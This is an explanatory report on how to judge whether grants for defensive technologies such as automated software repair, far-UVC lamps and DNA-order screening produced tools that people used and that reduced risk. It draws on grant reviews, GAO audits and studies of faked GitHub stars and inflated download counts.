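# Evaluating whether defensive technology grants led to deployed tools and reduced risk

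## Defensive technology grants and the chain from money to reduced risk

A defensive technology is one whose main use is to protect people or systems from attack, disease or accident, such as software that repairs security flaws or lamps that kill germs in indoor air. A defensive technology grant is money, or something worth money, that a government, foundation or company gives someone to create, test or deploy such a technology. The giver usually wants to make people safer and does not seek a financial return. Whether people become safer depends on a series of events after the payment that the giver mostly does not control.

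Funding and other support for defensive technology take different forms. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for software that finds and repairs flaws in other software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams. The UK government put £70 million from 2019 into a research programme aimed at the market potential of CHERI, a chip technology for better cyber security, according to *Digital Security by Design* from the research funder UKRI. Good Ventures' *University of Pretoria* describes a typical philanthropic grant. In February 2025 the US foundation awarded $754,525 for a two-year study of how much far-UVC light (a band of ultraviolet that inactivates airborne germs) it takes to stop tuberculosis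 passing from human patients to guinea pigs. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave away access to a model, promising up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations that search critical software for flaws, plus $4 million in cash for open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

These funders had different amounts of evidence when they gave their money. DARPA paid its top prizes after seeing the winning systems perform. The UK government committed its £70 million before anyone could know whether chipmakers and their customers would want the technology. The Pretoria researchers will produce a measurement, but someone else would still have to make and install the lamps. Anthropic's model already existed, so the uncertainty is in what the recipients do with it.

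One argument for funding these technologies ahead of others is d/acc, short for "defensive accelerationism". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes the core idea as building technologies that shift the balance between attackers and defenders toward defence, without handing more power to central authorities. He concedes that nobody can sort technologies perfectly into offensive and defensive. Anthropic, for example, says that the abilities that make its model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it good at fixing security flaws.

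### The chain

An evaluator can follow any of these grants through the same chain, from money to output, release, adoption, coverage and less harm. A grant can succeed at any step and still fail at the next.

Output is what the grant directly produced, such as code, a prototype or a paper. A grantee can hire good people, keep honest accounts and spend the whole grant on developing a vaccine, and still not produce one. Funders of ambitious work expect some projects to fail in this way. Buterin uses the word "moonshots" for the projects of Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall and supports work on Covid and other airborne diseases.

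Release means that people outside the team can get the output and are allowed to use it. All seven finalist systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had run in the final, but when DARPA announced the winners, the public could download only four of them. DARPA promised to release the other three within weeks. Some funders try to prevent this gap. According to *My techno-optimism*, Balvi insists that every project it funds be open source, so that anyone may read, change and reuse the work.

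Adoption means that people or organisations other than the tool's makers use it in real conditions. Publishing a tool does not ensure adoption. In the same announcement, DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate the technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure, which suggests they did not think publishing the code was enough. Somebody has to install a tool, learn it, check its results and keep it running, and the people who maintain important software may not have time.

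Coverage is the share of the people or systems exposed to a threat that a tool protects. It can stay low even when adoption looks high. Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker, recommended $890,000 for research led from the MIT Media Lab on ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that sellers can spot customers trying to buy something dangerous. (Its name has been Coefficient Giving since November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*.) Even if most large sellers adopted such a method, a person with bad intentions could look for a seller that had not, or buy a machine and make the DNA at home. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, a signed statement, calls on legislators to require screening for both orders and equipment. Because attackers choose where to shop, the share of dangerous orders that are checked matters more here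 than the number of sellers that screen.

Even full coverage may not reduce harm if a tool has low efficacy, which is the share of the harm it prevents where it is in use. For example, Anthropic reported that its model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that much other software uses to handle video. Automated testing tools had already run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anyone judging by that count alone would have thought the line was very safe.

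A far-UVC lamp may inactivate viruses in a test chamber but do little to reduce infections among a school's pupils if they infect one another on the bus. When Open Philanthropy recommended $3.2 million for far-UVC research at Columbia University, it asked for direct measurements of airborne disease transmission, "rather than just inactivation of pathogens".

A tool's effect depends on its coverage multiplied by its efficacy. In a made-up example, lamps hang in 30 per cent of a city's classrooms and prevent half of the infections there. They then prevent 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 per cent, of all classroom infections, provided that those rooms would otherwise be as risky as the others. If classrooms account for a fifth of the city's infections, lamps that halve infections in the rooms where they hang reduce the city's total by only about 3 per cent, before counting the further infections that the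 prevented cases would have caused.

### Compared with what

Risk reduction is the fall in the likelihood or size of a harm compared with a world without the tool. The definition includes likelihood because some defensive technologies guard against events that may never occur, such as the deliberate release of a dangerous virus. A drop in harm from one year to the next does not show that the grant worked, because attacks and epidemics rise and fall for many reasons.

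A grant's counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. It differs slightly from the tool's counterfactual because the tool might have existed anyway, either because a company was about to publish one like it or because the same engineers would have found other money. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the grant. The UK government's *Supplementary guidance to ICF results methodology notes* (2025) similarly defines results as additional if they go beyond those expected under "business as usual". The guidance covers climate finance, but its definition does not depend on climate. If a free tool arrives one year earlier because of a grant, and would otherwise have been just as good and just as popular, the grant's additional result is one year of protection.

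Additionality is easy to confuse with attribution, which means dividing the credit for a result among everyone who helped to cause it. The UK government tells its officials to assess additionality first and then divide credit only for the additional results. It also tells them to ignore the possibility that another donor would have funded the work. That may be sensible for a government reporting its own results, but a foundation choosing between projects has reason to care, because paying for something that another foundation was about to fund mostly frees up the other foundation's money. A counterfactual that includes other funders is therefore more useful for deciding where to give.

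### Public goods and the missing sales record

Many defensive technologies are public goods, which in economics means that people benefit from them without paying and one person's use does not reduce another's. A repair to FFmpeg fits this definition well, because it protects everyone whose software includes the corrected version, whether or not they have heard of FFmpeg, and protecting one person does not reduce the protection of another. An open-source vaccine fits only in part, because its recipe is a public good but two people cannot have the same dose. *d/acc* defines public goods more loosely, as projects that are valuable to very large groups of people but have no natural business model. This looser definition explains the role of grants, since a company that cannot charge the people it protects has little reason to protect them.

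Free tools are hard to evaluate because their makers have no sales records. A firm that sells security software knows who bought it and how many copies they took, and a customer who pays again the next year gives decent evidence that the product is worth the price. Anyone may copy a free tool, pass it on or build it into another product without telling its makers. They may have thousands of users they will never hear from, or almost none, and their income would be the same either way.

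Funders of public goods have no market to show what people value, so they rely on judgement. Buterin takes seriously the complaint that their funding lacks rigour, rewards whatever sounds good and favours insiders. He adds an example from quadratic funding, a matching scheme in which the number of donors counts for more than the size of their gifts. Critics found that it became a popularity contest that funded visible applications but not the obscure components those applications depend on.

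His own remedy, deep funding, asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two projects did more for a third, and by how much. The reasoning is that people are very bad at large questions. In one well-known study, they offered roughly $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Smaller questions probably do produce better answers, but the answers are still opinions, and a jury can agree on a tool's value without anyone having checked whether it stopped an attack.

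### An invented grant of £1 million

The later calculations use a made-up example in which a foundation gives £1 million to a small team to build a free tool that finds and repairs memory errors in open-source software. A memory error is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, and an attacker can sometimes use one to crash the machine or take control of it. Each open-source project's maintainers, the people who look after it, decide whether to accept a proposed repair.

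| Term | What it means for the £1 million tool |
|---|---|
| Output | A working program that finds memory errors and writes repairs for them |
| Release | Anyone can download the program and its code, under a licence that permits use and changes |
| Adoption | Maintainers outside the team run it on their own projects and accept its repairs |
| Coverage | Of all the systems that attackers could reach through memory errors in open-source software, the share that the tool protects |
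| Efficacy | The share of the harm from memory errors that the tool prevents on those systems |
| Risk reduction | The fall in the likelihood or size of that harm, compared with a world without the tool |
| Counterfactual | What maintainers, attackers and rival toolmakers would have done if the foundation had kept its £1 million |
| Additionality | The part of any of these results that needed the £1 million |

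Attackers can also download the tool, as they can many real ones, and use its error-finding half on projects whose maintainers never run it. In principle, the grant could make well-kept software safer and neglected software less safe, so an evaluator has to allow for the possibility that it increased risk overall.

### Who asks whether a grant worked

Funders evaluate grants to decide whether to renew, enlarge or stop them, or copy them elsewhere. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026) distinguishes appraisal, done before a decision to spend, from evaluation, done afterwards, and expects officials to plan the evaluation from the outset. Before spending, officials must explain how the proposal will lead to the outcome they want and describe what would happen without it. They must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to be too hopeful, by raising their cost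 estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. Under these rules, they decide on value for money, and an option that misses its objectives cannot be good value at any price. Funders can also bring in outside evaluators, and UKRI has published an independent impact evaluation of its chip programme.

Auditors start with a narrower job, checking whether the money was spent as the law and the grant agreement allowed and whether the records support the programme managers' claims. An auditor who checks only the accounts can properly pass a grant that protected nobody, but some public auditors also assess whether taxpayers got good value. Auditors use their findings to decide whether to approve the accounts or recommend changes in how an agency runs its grants.

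Donors who do not run programmes themselves have to choose what to fund next, perhaps between a software tool and a set of lamps. They need results they can compare across fields, and they seldom see a grantee's internal records. Owocki (2026) makes this complaint on behalf of Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects. *The d/acc Ecosystem* argues that d/acc already has a philosophy and now needs people to map and vet the projects so that money goes to "what actually reduces harm".

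Outside critics may doubt the whole approach and want to decide whether it deserves any money or political support. Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and governments must also slow the dangerous work down. To address this objection, an evaluator would need to know, in addition to the number of users, when the tool reached the people it was meant to protect and how much later it would have reached them without the grant.

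## Finding out what past grants paid for and produced

An evaluator has to find out what a grant produced before judging whether it made anyone safer. The usual method is a retrospective review, in which someone compares the results of a set of finished grants with what the funder hoped for. A reviewer can normally establish whether a grant produced something and, with more effort, whether anyone adopted it. None of the reviews and audits below measured how much a defensive tool reduced harm.

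### The steps of a review

The reviewer begins with a complete list of the grants a funder made in some period, with the date and size of each, including grants that went badly, grants that were returned and grants the funder would rather not discuss. The featured projects on the funder's website can't replace this list because they were selected.

A funder's public list of grants can be incomplete even when the funder is honest. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on threats to humanity's future such as advanced AI and pandemics, paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed the fund, report that 52 grantees asked it not to publish reports on their grants. Those grantees received $1.41 million, about 12 per cent of the money, and outsiders have very little information for judging what they did with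 it.

For each grant, the reviewer then finds the aim that the funder or grantee stated at the time and writes it down before looking at any results, because plans change and people tend to describe their projects by what they ended up doing. The best source is the application, then the grant agreement, then the announcement.

ACX Grants, a programme that Scott Alexander runs through his blog Astral Codex Ten, supported someone who wanted to change how the World Health Organization chooses flu strains for vaccines. After attending its meetings, the grantee decided that this was not feasible. The money mainly paid for computer modelling of how existing immunity would help in a flu pandemic, according to the blog's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. A reviewer who saw only the modelling would record a delivered project, while one who also had the original proposal would record a failed aim and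 a piece of research. The second record is more accurate, and fairer to a grantee who sensibly dropped an unworkable plan.

Reviewers then search for outputs in code repositories, papers, patents, company records and the news. It helps to spend equal time on each grant, because otherwise reviewers search longest for outputs from the projects they like. They should also record the source of each piece of evidence, since a grantee's blog post is weaker evidence than an independent test.

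A search misses a lot, so the reviewer also writes to every grantee with the same few questions: what they finished, where people can get it, who outside their team uses it, who else funded the work, and what went wrong. Some grantees will fail to reply for mundane reasons. For example, many ACX grantees told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere looked into some of the fund's early grants. He was surprised by how many grantees had left little trace online, and was at first inclined to think their projects had failed. After following up on some of them, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

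The reviewer rates each grant only after all this, using a scale chosen in advance. For defensive technology, it makes sense to base the scale on the early steps of the chain.

| Rating | What the reviewer needs to have seen |
|---|---|
| Returned | The grantee gave the money back or never took it |
| No output | The grantee or a written record confirms that the work ended with nothing to show |
| Output | Code, a prototype, data or a paper exists |
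| Release | People outside the team can get the tool and may use it |
| Adoption | At least one outside user confirms using it in real conditions |
| Cannot tell | Neither the search nor the grantee settles the matter |

A tool counts as adopted here if it has one confirmed user, and how widely people use it is measured separately. Reviewers are most tempted to leave out the "cannot tell" rating. Counting grants with that rating as failures makes the funder look worse than the evidence justifies, while dropping them from the total usually makes it look better than it should.

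Finally, a second person rates a random sample of the grants without seeing the first person's ratings. Suppose two reviewers sort ten grants into "in use" and "not in use" and agree on eight. If each puts half the grants in each pile, they would agree on about five by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond luck by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. That is respectable, but the ratings of two grants still depended on who did them, and the reviewers should revisit those grants to find out why.

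### What reviews of small grants have found

Sempere's review covered 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had at least two years to produce something before the review.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
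| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40 per cent of the money. Without the six grants that Sempere could find little about, the share would be 11 of 17, or 65 per cent. Those six received more money than any other group, so a fair verdict on the fund depends heavily on how they turned out. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, which he found disappointing at first but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

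He deliberately kept the method light, working mostly alone, searching Google and two online forums, and contacting few grantees. His scale also depends on what the funder had expected, so a grant can do well because little was expected of it. He sometimes found the funder's published reasoning opaque.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to a maker of videos about AI safety, whose average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. The other covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, which he rated as successful as expected, largely based on the organiser's own account. He kept the other assessments private because they were speculative and a bad public review could hurt people who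 had taken a reasonable risk. Those are good reasons, but the public can't check those ratings or see how any defensive tool fared.

The fund's managers have since publicly agreed that they should publish more reviews. They say they have published few because they were unhappy with some evaluation work they commissioned and because other duties took up their time. The fund does collect progress reports every six months. The managers have also made some light internal checks on their grants for people learning new skills, and they think those grants were often useful, but outsiders can't assess the checks until they are published.

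Alexander disclosed much more about ACX Grants. He published an entry for each of 73 grants, which cost about $3 million in total. Forty came from a round he announced in late 2021 and 33 from a round in early 2024, so the updates came about three years after the older grants and one year after the newer ones. Most entries quote the grantee, then add Alexander's comments. He recorded no update or no response for 13 of the 40 older grants and 4 of the 33 newer ones.

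Alexander did not use a fixed scale, so there is no success rate. He acknowledges that he can conclude little from some of the outputs. One grant, for example, led to a published survey on whether the public accepts trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, but he cannot tell whether the paper changed anyone's mind.

Perhaps six of the 73 grants were for defensive technology, depending on where one draws the line, if we leave out lobbying, general research and treatments for people who are already ill. One team found that ordinary ozone scrubbers can deal with the ozone that far-UVC lamps produce, and has posted a paper. Another, working on mosquito-killing drones, had built a cheap sonar that tracks the insects from more than three metres away, but was still fitting it to a drone. A third designed a way for householders to sample their tap water for dangerous microbes,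 and helped two of them do it.

Alexander received no update from the makers of an open-source Covid vaccine or from a project on mobile slaughterhouses to prevent African swine fever. His impression is that the vaccine makers produced a vaccine but never got past the regulatory, ethical and practical obstacles to deploying it. The sixth is the flu grant that turned into modelling.

On this evidence, the water project is the only one of the six with outside users, and it had two. Alexander's list of what his grantees have already accomplished includes no defensive technology. He puts the drones and far-UVC light on a separate list of things that have not yet arrived but that he remains optimistic about.

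Larger funders publish plenty about their grantees, but often not in a form that a reviewer can use. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) includes a company that has distributed 3 million sickle cell tests across 40 countries. A reader cannot work out a success rate from such highlights, because the foundation selected them from a portfolio to which it added over $400 million of grants that year. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) calls the early results of more than 60 grants "encouraging", but those grants were for charitable giving and careers, and the judgement is the funder's own. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a retrospective review of its grants for defensive technology, such as the DNA screening and far-UVC research that it supported as Open Philanthropy.

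### Transition rates at the Pentagon

The US military has been trying for years to count transitions, its term for technologies moving from research to a user or a purchasing programme. Much of this technology is weaponry, but anyone counting the results of defensive grants will face the same problems.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its report *Defense Technology Development* (2013) examined 20 programmes meant to get new technology to military users. On average, the programmes reported transitions for over 70 per cent of their projects, but nearly a quarter of those transitions were to organisations such as test centres or companies that would develop the technology further. Most programmes stopped tracking projects when funding ended or soon afterwards.

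A Navy review board followed 155 products that the Future Naval Capabilities programme had delivered to purchasing programmes between 2006 and 2011. Of these, 21 per cent reached the fleet, 35 per cent were still with the purchasing programmes and 44 per cent failed to deploy. Excluding those still pending, about one in three reached the fleet (21 ÷ 65).

The same Navy programme reported a transition rate of 86 per cent. If the two figures described the same projects, about 18 in every 100 would have reached the fleet by then (0.86 × 0.21). The projects probably do not match exactly, because programmes reported their rates over different periods. Even so, handing a product over was far easier than getting sailors to use it.

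GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programmes that DARPA, the agency behind the AI Cyber Challenge, had successfully completed over five years. GAO found that DARPA had some successes in transition, but DARPA defined and assessed transition too inconsistently for GAO to report a reliable overall rate. GAO instead examined a random sample of ten programmes to see what had helped. The most important factors were demand from the military or business and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually visible at the start, so a funder could check for them before awarding a grant.

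GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess its plans for transition, train its managers better and share more technical data from finished programmes. The Defense Department did not agree to any of this, and officials replied that a DARPA office already tracked the final transition status of programmes. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented. Both sides may be right, because an office can track every programme's outcome and still have no usable transition rate if it keeps changing what it counts.

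GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) gives a rate of 51 per cent for projects moving to production at the unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology. The unit made 450 prototype agreements between 2016 and 2023, and 62 of them, or 14 per cent, moved to production. Some of the 450 were still under way, so it would be unfair to count all the others as failures. The 51 per cent is higher because it leaves out projects that never completed a prototype, and because it counts projects, each of which can have several agreements.

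GAO also looked at the unit's targets. The unit aimed to make each award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal, but according to its records, 85 per cent of awards took longer. It set a target for transitions only in some years, so it was better able to judge how late its awards were than whether enough of its technology was reaching soldiers.

The figures also depend on when the review takes place. The unit had two finished prototypes of a small undersea vehicle in 2019, and one of them received a Navy production contract in 2023, so a review in 2021 would have found no transition. A project closer to defensive technology, which used commercial data to spot malicious activity online, moved faster. By September 2024, within two years of the last of its four prototypes being finished, US Cyber Command had given production awards to three of them. An award is good evidence that a customer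 wanted the tool, though a customer can buy software and hardly use it.

The highest transition rates are the most recent. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports that 42 of 50 projects (84 per cent) in prototyping programmes run by the Pentagon's technology office made the transition in 2023, as did 11 of 14 (79 per cent) in 2024. The office counts a transition when it transfers a prototype to an established military programme, whether or not anyone in the field ever uses it.

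The office also lacks data on some projects. One official estimated that it has data on only 70 to 80 per cent of the technology projects under way in the armed services. Other officials told GAO that the services worry about how the office will use the data and do not seem to have a full view of their own projects. Air Force officials disagreed, saying the office already receives more data than it can analyse. In 2024 the Pentagon set up a group to track transitions properly, and in August 2025 the office reported that this work was continuing.

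### When nobody keeps the record

Some funders do not track results after a grant ends. *The EU Spends Big on Border Tech* (Chiusi, 2025) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, sent access-to-information requests about EU border security research to the Research Executive Agency, which manages the grants. The agency replied that it had no documents on what happened to the results after the projects ended. It had no final impact assessments, deployment case studies or monitoring reports on uptake.

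Grantees must make their best effort to use the results, or have others use them, within four years of a project's end. The agency said it had no legal obligation to track whether they did, and it did not say which grantees had.

Some of the projects did produce technology that was put to use. Researchers from another group found technology from two of them in use in Greece, near the Evros river, and AlgorithmWatch found components from two more in use. A 2022 report for the European Commission listed more than 50 examples of uptake. Chiusi reasonably suspects that someone at the Commission has the documents that report relied on.

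In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed people who had taken part in more than three EU security research projects. Of these, 23 per cent said most of the projects had reached the market, 66 per cent said only some had reached it or gone on to further development or adoption elsewhere, and 9 per cent said none had. Respondents were judging projects they had worked on, so their answers are more likely to overstate success than understate it. Whether border surveillance protects people is disputed, but an agency without records cannot show its critics that the technology worked or learn from the projects that failed.

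### Which grants go missing

Gaps in the record are rarely random, which makes them more damaging. A grantee whose tool has thousands of users will enjoy answering a funder's questions, but one whose project collapsed may delay replying until it is too embarrassing, or may have left the organisation. If failed grantees are less likely to reply, successes will be overrepresented in the sample.

A missing update is still weak evidence about any one grant. The Good Science Project, which works on improving federal research funding in the US, sent Alexander no update, yet he counts it among his most impressive grantees. He could find no trace of others on his list who did not reply. Two grantees told him that they had returned the money, one after finding the research harder than expected. Reviewers should treat such honesty as a good result, or future grantees will learn not to report problems.

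Outsiders can't tell whether confidential grants did better or worse than the rest. Defensive work may be especially likely to be kept confidential, since a detailed account of a defence can help an attacker get around it. The people behind a biosecurity centre at Stanford told Alexander that their project had gone well and asked him to keep the details private. Another of his grantees, which campaigns for a pandemic response team at the US drug regulator, also asked for privacy, and he hints that things were not going well. A funder that knows the outcomes can publish the number of confidential grants at each rating without naming any, as long as there are enough that readers can't work out which grant got which rating.

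Reviewers often know the grantees, especially in small fields. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. This was honest, but it shrank an already small sample. A second reviewer could have rated those grants.

Alexander judged grants he had chosen himself, largely on evidence the grantees had written. He noticed that applicants who wrote well tended to turn out to be good bets, and admitted that this was a self-serving finding for a blogger. The pattern may be real, but people who write good applications also write good progress reports, so they would look like good bets even if their work were no better than anyone else's. He has a similar worry about his lobbying grantees, who may just be better than scientists at sounding successful.

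### Forty grants, sixteen of them unknown

A reviewer can work out how much the untraced grants matter. Suppose a foundation has made 40 grants for defensive tools. The reviewer traces 24 of them and confirms that 12 led to a tool in use. The success rate among the traced grants is 12 ÷ 24, or 50 per cent.

Nobody knows what happened to the other 16, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30 per cent (12 ÷ 40, if none of them led to a tool in use) to 70 per cent (28 ÷ 40, if all of them did).

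If a reviewer traces T of N grants and finds that U of those led to a tool in use, the lowest possible rate for the whole portfolio is U ÷ N and the highest is (U + N − T) ÷ N. The gap between them is (N − T) ÷ N, the share of grants the reviewer could not trace, which here is 40 per cent. More work on the 24 traced grants will not narrow it. Unlike a statistical margin of error, which comes from studying a random sample, the gap would not shrink with a larger portfolio if the same share of grants were missing.

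The headline rate of 50 per cent is correct only if the 16 untraced grants succeeded as often as the traced ones, which would mean eight successes. If failed grantees are less likely to reply, 50 per cent is too high. If the untraced grants succeeded half as often, they would add four tools in use, and the overall rate would be 16 ÷ 40, or 40 per cent.

The reviewer's time is therefore best spent on the missing grants. Suppose that a few days of phone calls settle ten of the 16, and two of those ten led to a tool in use. The reviewer has now traced 34 grants and found 14 successes, so the success rate among traced grants falls to 41 per cent. The possible range for all 40 grants narrows to between 35 per cent (14 ÷ 40) and 50 per cent (20 ÷ 40). The foundation's original claim can now be true only if all six remaining grants succeeded.

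These limits assume that the reviewer rated the traced grants correctly. If a second reviewer checked the 12 successes and found that three were supported only by the grantees' own claims, those three would move to "cannot tell". The lowest possible rate would drop from 30 to 22.5 per cent (9 ÷ 40), and the highest would stay at 70 per cent.

The same calculation works on Sempere's figures. Adding back the five grants he left out gives 28 grants, of which 11 did at least as well as expected, 6 fell short and 11 are unknown. The share that met expectations could be anything from 39 to 79 per cent, so a donor who wanted at least half the grants to meet expectations could not tell whether they had.

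## Measuring whether a funded tool is in use

A reviewer can count a tool as adopted with one confirmed outside user. A foundation that has spent £1 million will also want to know how many other people use it, how often, and whether they include those most at risk. The easiest numbers to collect are the least useful for answering these questions.

Suppose the invented tool for memory errors has these figures two years after its release.

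| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Downloads | 50,000 |
| Distinct organisations that have tried it | 2,000 |
| Active users, meaning organisations that ran it in the past month | 300 |
| Users among the 1,000 open-source projects that matter most | 40 |

The foundation's press office would probably lead with the 50,000. The 40 matters most to anyone who wants to know whether people are safer.

### Stars and downloads

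GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, lets anyone with an account star a project and shows the total on the project's page, so the count is easy to look up. People can star a project without running the software, and some do it to bookmark the project or encourage a friend. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) nonetheless treated stars as a reliable measure of popularity.

GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars in records from July 2019 to December 2024, and 18,617 projects that appeared to have benefited from campaigns to collect them. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of €0.08 for a star that GitHub will probably remove within a month, and €0.80 for one from a more convincing account.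 At the higher price, a grantee could buy 1,000 stars for €800.

Extra stars do not seem to bring extra users. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, asked acquaintances to star 100 randomly chosen new Python packages and bought another 50 stars each for 25 of them. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads.

Downloads are better evidence. Public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, count how often computers fetch each package. *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) calls npm's counts the closest available measure of use, and far better than GitHub stars. It also notes that the counts mix real users with bots and mirrors (servers that keep a copy of a whole registry), and *SpellBound* (2020) says the same about PyPI. An evaluator can remove some of this traffic from PyPI's counts, because its logs record which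 program made each download.

Even the filtered download figure is not a count of people. Many developers use build servers, which reassemble a program whenever someone changes it, and each rebuild may fetch the tool again. If 200 organisations each fetched the tool this way once every working day, they would produce 50,000 downloads a year (200 × 250 days).

Downloads are also easy to fake. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood ran a script that repeatedly downloaded randomly chosen packages. It raised the median count from about 20 to 100, and the fake downloads passed as human. Download counts can also be too low, because a Linux distribution may take one copy of a tool and pass it on to millions of computers.

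Some evaluators instead count a tool's dependents, the other packages that build on it. These counts can also be faked. Swierzy and colleagues found 71,710 spam packages on npm, about 2 per cent of all publicly listed packages. People had apparently created them to profit from tea, a scheme that rewards projects partly for how many others depend on them. Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were among these spam packages.

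Funders who plan to pay grantees by results risk rewarding faked popularity. People who fake popularity usually inflate only the number that earns them money, so comparing several numbers helps. Some suspicious projects had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week. Swierzy and colleagues also recommend looking at how the numbers grew over time, since a history is harder to fake than a total.

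### Organisations and active users

Counting distinct organisations instead of downloads removes most of the repetition. The grantee can invite users to register for security updates, or search public code for the settings file the tool leaves behind. Both methods will miss some organisations, because companies often keep their security tools private. The evaluator should ask for the organisations' names, because 2,000 organisations that answer their email are much harder to invent than 2,000 downloads.

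A count of companies using a tool treats a company where one engineer briefly tried it the same as a company that runs it on everything. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) reports that six project committees at the Apache Software Foundation were testing a safer system for publishing software. Alpha-Omega, which makes grants for open-source security, was supporting that work. The six committees were real users, but a test can end without adoption.

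An evaluator can estimate how many organisations that tried a tool now use it regularly by contacting a random sample of them. Suppose 2,000 organisations tried the tool, and 15 of 100 chosen at random have run it in the past month. The estimate is then 15 per cent, or 300 active users, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 190 to 470. The estimate also assumes that everyone replies, but organisations that gave up on the tool are less likely to.

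Grantees can also build the tool so that it reports back each time it runs, if the user agrees. Security-minded people tend to switch such reporting off, so it may most undercount the users the funder cares about most. It can also overcount use, since a scheduled job may run every night for years without anyone reading its results. For a tool that repairs flaws, a better definition of an active user is a maintainer who has accepted at least one of its repairs in the past three months. Accepted repairs to open-source projects are public, so the evaluator can check them without relying on the grantee.

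The number of active users can stay steady while many users come and go. If 50 organisations take up the tool each month and 50 others drop it, the grantee can report 300 active users every month even if few stay for long. The evaluator can detect this turnover by following the organisations that started in the same month and recording how many still use the tool six and twelve months later.

### Coverage

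None of these counts takes account of the people who do not use the tool, as coverage does.

Coverage = n ÷ N

Here N is the number of exposed projects and n is the number of those that use the tool. For the invented grant, coverage is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 per cent. The other 260 active users maintain projects outside the list. The tool may help them, but they do not count towards coverage of the projects that matter most.

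The evaluator has to choose the 1,000 before finding out who uses the tool, or the list will tend to contain too many users. Published rankings of important projects can help, though a ranking based on direct dependents would have included the npm spam. When Swierzy and colleagues also counted indirect dependents, meaning packages that rely on a project through other packages, no spam appeared in the top 1,000.

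The evaluator can check all 1,000 projects or a random sample of them. If 8 of 200 randomly chosen projects use the tool, the estimate is again 4 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 7 per cent.

The simple formula counts every project equally, although a flaw may expose a few thousand computers in one project and billions in another. Weighted coverage corrects for this by giving each project a weight, w, for its exposure, such as the number of systems that run it. The evaluator then sets u to 1 if the project uses the tool and 0 if it does not.

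Weighted coverage = (sum of w × u over all N projects) ÷ (sum of w over all N projects)

Suppose the 100 biggest projects each carry 0.7 per cent of the exposure, or 70 per cent in total, and the other 900 each carry about 0.033 per cent, or 30 per cent in total. If ten of the tool's 40 users are among the biggest projects, weighted coverage is about 8 per cent (10 × 0.7 plus 30 × 0.033). It is 1.3 per cent if none of them are and 28 per cent if all 40 are. Unweighted coverage is 4 per cent in all three cases.

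Weighting requires judgement, because weighting by number of installations ranks a popular game above software used in a few hundred hospitals, and weighting by possible harm requires an estimate of that harm. It is best to publish the unweighted figure as well, and to show how much the weighted one changes under other reasonable weights. Calculating risk reduction from coverage also requires an estimate of how well the tool works.

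### Use after the funding ends

The most convincing evidence of adoption is that people keep using a tool when no grant is paying for its upkeep or installation help. If 180 of the 300 active users still run the tool a year after the grant ends, 60 per cent have stayed. The evaluator should calculate the same figure for the 40 important projects. Funders need to plan and budget for this check because the grantee has no obligation to answer questions once the agreement expires. Most of the Pentagon programmes GAO examined in 2013 had stopped tracking projects by then.

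This measure can also be misleading. Another funder may have taken over the costs, so the tool may still depend on grants. Software can also stay on a computer for years after its developers stop maintaining it, and an unmaintained security tool may give attackers a way in.

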